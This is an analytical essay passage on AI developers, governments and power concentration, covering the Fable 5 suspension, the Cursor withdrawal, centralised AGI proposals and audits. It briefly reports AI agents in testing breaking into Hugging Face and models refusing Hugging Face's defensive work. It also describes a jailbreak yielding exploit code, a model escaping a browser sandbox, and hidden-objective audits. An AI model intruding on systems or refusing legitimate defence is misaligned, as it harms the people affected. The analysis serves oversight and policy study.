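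There were two designations, and Lin's August ruling did not remove the one that the Washington court was considering. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that after her ruling, a senior defence official, Emil Michael, declared that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. The remaining designation also explains why he appeared to defy the ruling.

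The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. The courts therefore left the department with much narrower restrictions than Trump and Hegseth had announced, though even the narrower ones cost Anthropic military business.

Anthropic could veto some uses of its own product, but it couldn't stop the department from buying a different one. Lin (2026) stated in her March order that the department was free to change suppliers, but objected to the additional punishment. In Pettit's terms, a state that threatens a company's other business attaches a penalty to the company's choice, whereas a buyer who goes elsewhere only declines an offer.

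The case also complicates a safeguard against AI-enabled coups proposed by Davidson and colleagues, who want AI systems to refuse some orders, as a conscientious soldier would. The Washington ruling suggests that a defence department may treat a supplier that builds in refusals as a security risk. The department also had a reasonable concern, because a private company that can disable an army's tools has power that no voter gave it. A law stating which orders military AI must refuse would address both concerns better than leaving the choice to the department or the supplier.

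### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone three days later.

Anthropic cut off access to the models after an order from the Commerce Department. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order required a licence before any foreign national could have access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too.

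A fault tree for the suspension has two causes, the department's order and the lack of a nationality check. The order alone was enough to end access for users who were not American. Americans lost access only because the check was also missing, so a working check would have kept the models available to them.

The immediate reason was a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

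The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded. The administration's account comes mainly from unnamed officials in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the jailbreak, but the claims about its private talks with officials come from unnamed people close to the company.

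| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The full hacking abilities of the more powerful version | Routine defensive work that weaker models could also do |
| The release | Officials asked for a pause and Anthropic went ahead | The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release |
| Response to the concerns | Anthropic brushed them off | Officials gave no details at first, asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and Anthropic never refused to fix a problem |

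Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It also wrote that government researchers who later tested its safeguards agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims. The administration had an interest in defending its order, and Just Security noted at the time that the administration had published neither the order nor its reasons. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how much this particular jailbreak achieved, but it does not establish what each side said by telephone.

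The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend these controls to remote access, which suggests that the department might not already have had that power. However, Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis.

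Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree before the order took effect. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place for the letter and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He also denied that the decision had been based on a phone call and said the government made its own assessments of such models.

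More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts later asked the government to lift the restrictions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the law's requirements for consultation and public notice, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

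The suspension ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June a letter from the department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, though according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

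Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. An executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers could show the government new models before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. A developer may comply because it fears another letter, even if the department never sends one. Pettit worries about power that can have this effect without being used. An emergency power to stop a dangerous release could still be valuable if someone outside the department had to review its use promptly.

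### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also withdraw a model without a government order. Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. The reporters Shah and Kalia write that SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the arrangement.

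OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also wanted more assurance about how customers would use Astra, its next model. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

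Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said he was sorry about the decision and that the companies were talking. According to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* quotes Musk writing that he "couldn't care less" and calling OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. OpenAI and Musk had recently fought a lawsuit, and his company sells a competing model. OpenAI may have had real concerns about its contract and may also have welcomed a chance to hurt a rival.

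OpenAI proposed ending Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and withheld future models in the meantime. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor could choose to end access sooner. These announcements show what OpenAI planned, but not whether access ended on that date.

To a programmer, a model that its supplier has withdrawn looks much like one that has broken down. When Cursor blamed Grok and Claude for its disruption on 3 September, engineers at the companies that run those models were trying to restore service. If a supplier chose to withdraw a model, better engineering would not bring it back, and Cursor would need a new agreement or another supplier.

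Cursor had 76 days to prepare, whereas Fable 5's users had almost no warning. OpenAI was not a single point of failure for most Cursor users. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude on the platform. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts for chat and some other tasks, but not for features such as autocomplete.

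Cursor's remaining options are not fully independent. SpaceX owns both Cursor and Grok, and it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. In a dispute between SpaceX and Anthropic, Cursor could lose access to Claude, and Anthropic could lose some of the computing capacity it relies on. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a dispute, but their customers have no say in whether one happens.

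### From these disputes to larger concentrations of power

These cases show that a few people can already make major decisions about AI on their own. Four directors could dismiss a chief executive, one department could make a model unavailable worldwide, and apparently one employee could change a chatbot's political output. The cases also suggest that resistance works when the decision-maker needs something from those resisting. OpenAI's staff won within five days because the company needed them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in about two and a half weeks by offering a fix that the Commerce Department wanted. It had much less leverage over the Defense Department, which could buy from its competitors, and a designation from March was still in force in September.

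These five disputes were chosen because one party acted alone, so they cannot show how often such power leads to harm. They also leave out cases that nobody noticed. People caught the change to Grok because the chatbot brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, but a subtler change that affected only answers about politics might have lasted for months.

Davidson and colleagues describe a larger danger that depends on AI replacing the people who can resist and on existing checks failing to adapt. None of these cases tests that directly, because everyone involved still needed human staff, and most faced courts, rivals or customers who could go elsewhere. The harm was also limited and mostly reversible. A developer or government that no longer needed human workers and had no capable rival might behave quite differently from these organisations, even if the same people were in charge.

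## One AI project or several, and the safeguards proposed for each

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and the government that regulates them does not build frontier models itself. Some proposals would replace the competing companies with a single project under the US government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. This would leave fewer developers who could cause an accident, but also no rival who could expose or resist the people in charge.

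### The case for a single project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a government might do this without buying the companies. The Defense Production Act lets a president control the supply of scarce materials and require firms to accept certain contracts. The government might use it to reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train the largest models. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

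People who favour a single project have different aims for it. The commission wanted to beat China. Others hope that a project with no domestic competitor would be free to slow down when its models became dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, points out that one project could set a single threshold for pausing and keep to it. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. These aims conflict, because a government that had created the project to win a race would find it politically hard to pause.

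### Racing, theft, accidents and checks

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one AI project with having several. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it and also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe it as a rough research note.

Companies that fear being overtaken may neglect safety, and a single project would remove most of that pressure within the West. This benefit would be smaller if regulators could restrain competing companies anyway. But competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products, provided customers can tell which products are safer.

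The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power should speed up American work, and a longer lead would leave more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to delay the project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project.

A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to attack, and the government could protect it with its best defences. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. However, a huge project would have many staff and buildings to protect, and its greater value would attract more serious attacks. The government could also help to protect several companies. Forethought therefore expects centralisation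 to help more against terrorists and other weaker thieves than against China, which would try harder to steal the models.

More projects also mean more parties who could cause an accident, much as in the unilateralist's curse. If five projects each have a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6%. A single project would be safer on this count if its chance of an accident were lower than that. But if the five projects used the same methods and always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 2%, and merging them would not reduce it. The accident argument for centralising is therefore weaker when developers use similar methods.

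The strongest argument against a single project is that it would have no rivals to check its leaders. It could also keep its best AI for itself without losing customers to competitors. It would work closely with the president, which would merge two centres of power. Its designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought considers such limits less reliable than competition, because the project could abandon them and still survive.

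### What the choice depends on

Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but is more confident that nobody should feel sure it would be good. The answer depends on several facts that nobody yet knows:

- how strongly China would respond;
- whether regulation could restrain racing between companies;
- whether the government could protect several projects as well as one;
- whether one company would pull far ahead of its rivals even without centralisation;
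- how likely developers are to lose control of advanced AI.

To see why the last of these matters so much, let t be the chance that competing projects lose control of AI, and suppose a single project would reduce it by a fraction f. Centralising would also raise the chance that a few people seize lasting power, by an amount g. If the two outcomes are equally bad, centralising is worthwhile when

f × t > g

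If f is one fifth, someone who puts t at 10% should accept centralisation only if it raises the risk of a seizure of power by less than 2 percentage points, while someone who puts t at 50% could accept an increase of up to 10 points. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do, which helps explain their conclusion. If a single project provoked China into racing harder, f might be negative, and centralising would then make both dangers worse.

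Some people think the debate is pointless because rising costs will eventually leave only one project. Forethought replies that a second project can pay for itself if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it. For example, if development costs $100 billion and customers would spend $250 billion, two developers could each take $125 billion and make a profit. Competition would probably lower prices, so the threshold may be higher.

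Some arrangements fall between one project and several. A central project could train and test the models, and private companies could adapt and sell them. Or several companies could train models but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which the organisation calls work in progress, explores a project run jointly by several governments. Forethought expects the difference between a good and a bad version of either a single project or several to matter more than the number of projects.

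### Safeguards within a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project, including internal audits, protected channels for dissent and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Her rules for pausing would make the project easy to stop and hard to restart. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but extending the halt beyond a short period would require approval from more senior people, which would limit what a saboteur could do. Before each major step, such as using a new model inside the project, the staff would have to convince a supermajority of an expert board that the step was safe.

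One person could block the project for a short time, but many would have to agree before it could pass a checkpoint. This makes sense if an accident would be much worse than a delay. Congress would give the board binding authority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members in the same way as those of the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The Senate must approve that board's members, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party.

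The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would judge only technical safety, and other officials would decide what to use the AI for. A system that always obeyed the president, even when the president broke the law, might therefore pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentrated power largely outside the scope of her paper, though she wants the project to prepare for insiders trying to seize power. Davidson and colleagues would add oversight by courts and legislative committees, and suggest that the legislature approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders.

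### Sharing AI and buying it from several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues would give different groups access to different AI abilities, so that a few people could not have exclusive use of the best AI. They would usually make AI that gives strategic advice available to everyone. Employees and auditors would have the best AI for AI research, so that executives could not use it to hide something the auditors lacked the skill to find. The public would not have access to AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies would oversee its use.

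Sharing an AI model makes exclusive access less likely, but each new recipient can act alone and might misuse the model or let someone steal it. Developers could log what everyone does with the model and have several people review the logs. The logs would need protection, because a government might want to see what the opposition had asked its AI adviser. Sharing also achieves little if only one party has enough computing power to run many copies of the model.

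Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that a supplier who had secretly made its systems loyal to itself would control only some of the weapons. This works only if the suppliers use AI from different developers, because a single shared developer could still compromise every weapon. Using several suppliers also gives hackers more companies to attack, and the different systems may not work well together in a war.

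Another suggestion is an off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI doesn't behave as its developers intended. It would help against a malfunction or a coup by the weapons' manufacturer. However, anyone who captured the switch could disarm the country, so the army would have to decide how many people must agree to use it, as with the five keyholders.

### Rules for what AI will refuse to do

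Some developers have already promised not to help people seize power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The second promise reduces racing, but keeping it would leave one fewer independent developer. OpenAI's model specification, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

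Anthropic made a more direct commitment in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" whose cooperation such seizures have always needed. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people who hold it gained it by a fair process, remain accountable, and act openly. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully follow it.

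Rules like these could partly replace the check that human clerks and soldiers provide. But a company that writes the rules also decides what counts as legitimate, which was part of the Defense Department's complaint about Anthropic.

Many steps towards a coup look like ordinary work, so a model may be unable to distinguish a plot from lobbying, or an attacker searching for software flaws from an engineer who wants to fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that people review patterns of use over many sessions. They are also concerned about the non-refusing versions of models that developers keep for research. A company could require several people's permission to use these versions, or avoid making them at all.

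### Audits for hidden loyalties

An audit for hidden loyalties checks whether a developer has trained concealed objectives into a model. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, but the team that could only send the model questions did not. An auditor therefore probably needs to see how the developer made the model as well as how it behaves.

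Because auditors may miss a well-hidden loyalty, Davidson and colleagues would also make loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would write the rules, prepare the training data and train the model, and more than one person would review all the code. Auditors could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, which would reveal any later change. These checks reduce the risk of secret control, but they slow the work and let more people see material worth stealing.

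### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot later cut off the people who have downloaded them. This protects users against outages and against a supplier's decision to withdraw service.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, needed this protection in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but the models refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

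Publishing weights also helps attackers, because they can remove a model's refusals and nobody can recall the copies. As a compromise, Forethought suggests keeping the leading developer from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Rivals could then stay within a known distance of the leader without the weights becoming public, though someone could also steal the weights from any of the buyers.

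### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to choose between wide and narrow access when it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In separate OpenAI tests, Astra escaped a web browser's protective barrier and gained full control of an operating system.

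OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In one set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for OpenAI's previous model, but about one in twelve still succeeded. The company therefore also planned to limit Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, while making the model itself widely available. According to Forlini, the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

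The restriction made it harder for criminals to use Astra, but it also gave the few organisations with access an advantage over everyone else. They could find flaws in other people's systems, while the owners of those systems had no comparable tool. To see how the two risks interact, suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance a year of using a newly discovered flaw in an attack, and each of the others has a 20% chance of finding the same flaw first and getting it fixed.

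| Organisations with access | Yearly chance of a successful attack, if every flaw can be fixed | The same, if one flaw in ten cannot be fixed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 1.0% |

Giving five organisations access instead of one adds potential attackers faster than it adds protection. With a hundred, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether people can fix the flaws. Wide access is therefore most attractive for flaws that people can fix quickly, and least attractive for those in old equipment that nobody can update. The figures are invented, however, and count every attack as equally harmful. An organisation with sole access might do far more damage than one of a hundred, because nobody else would understand its methods or be able to respond in kind.

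Davidson and colleagues recommend giving hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems. They also want several independent parties to monitor this work, so that nobody can find a flaw and secretly keep it for later use. OpenAI's approach follows the first recommendation, but OpenAI planned to monitor the testers itself. A legislature or an independent inspector could review the list of users and what they did without receiving the hacking tools. That would reduce the danger of exclusive access and avoid adding another potential attacker.

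Access has since widened. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the users of its cyber models or tools. But on 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it considers better than Astra at most cyber tasks, and again offered it first to a limited number of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers feel the limits leave defenders behind attackers who use open models with their safeguards removed. If this pattern continues, older abilities will keep spreading while a few organisations always have the newest ones. The danger depends on whether everyone else can fix their systems before those few could exploit them.

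### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

An outside evaluator may test a model shortly before release, or may be embedded in the company with continuing access. An embedded evaluator can see models that the company uses internally but has not released. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access or pay may hesitate to criticise it, and each additional insider could leak secrets. If every developer hired the same firm, they would all share its blind spots.

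On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers of safeguards. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

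The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments rather than a law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no official auditor and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, does not specify a single way of testing. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. This is a fair question, although her own firm sells AI audits and could profit from stricter requirements.

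On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The director of national intelligence will lead it, and its members include the vice-president and treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three belong to the executive branch, so the force adds little independent oversight of the president.

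Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and announce how it will put its controls into effect.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance.

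These dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their commitments, but do not make the accord enforceable. The accord mainly addresses cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission. An auditor could check for those risks without checking whether a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive. The board committee may also be a weak check where one person can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

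### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

The people most able to abuse AI may also be the most able to dismiss an auditor or rewrite a model's rules. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but give several reasons for having them anyway. Some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. Removing others would harm legislators, companies or officials who could resist together. A leader would also have a harder time finding an excuse to remove a safeguard that barely slows ordinary work.

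They also expect many leaders to seize power only if an easy opportunity arises. If, for example, 70% of attempts were opportunistic and safeguards prevented 80% of those, attempts would fall by 56%, even if the safeguards never stopped a determined leader. Leaders who do not know who will have the best AI in future also have a selfish reason to support limits now, because a rival might otherwise use it against them.

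This is a good argument for adopting safeguards early, while no one is strong enough to refuse them. It is less convincing about contracts with governments. A government may penalise a supplier that insists on limits, or turn to another, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed. A contract protects the public from a government only if courts enforce it and no other supplier offers to do what the first refused.

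Forethought shares this doubt about a central project, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A leader can dismiss a board or cancel an audit more easily than get rid of a rival developer with its own AI. Largely for that reason, Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.
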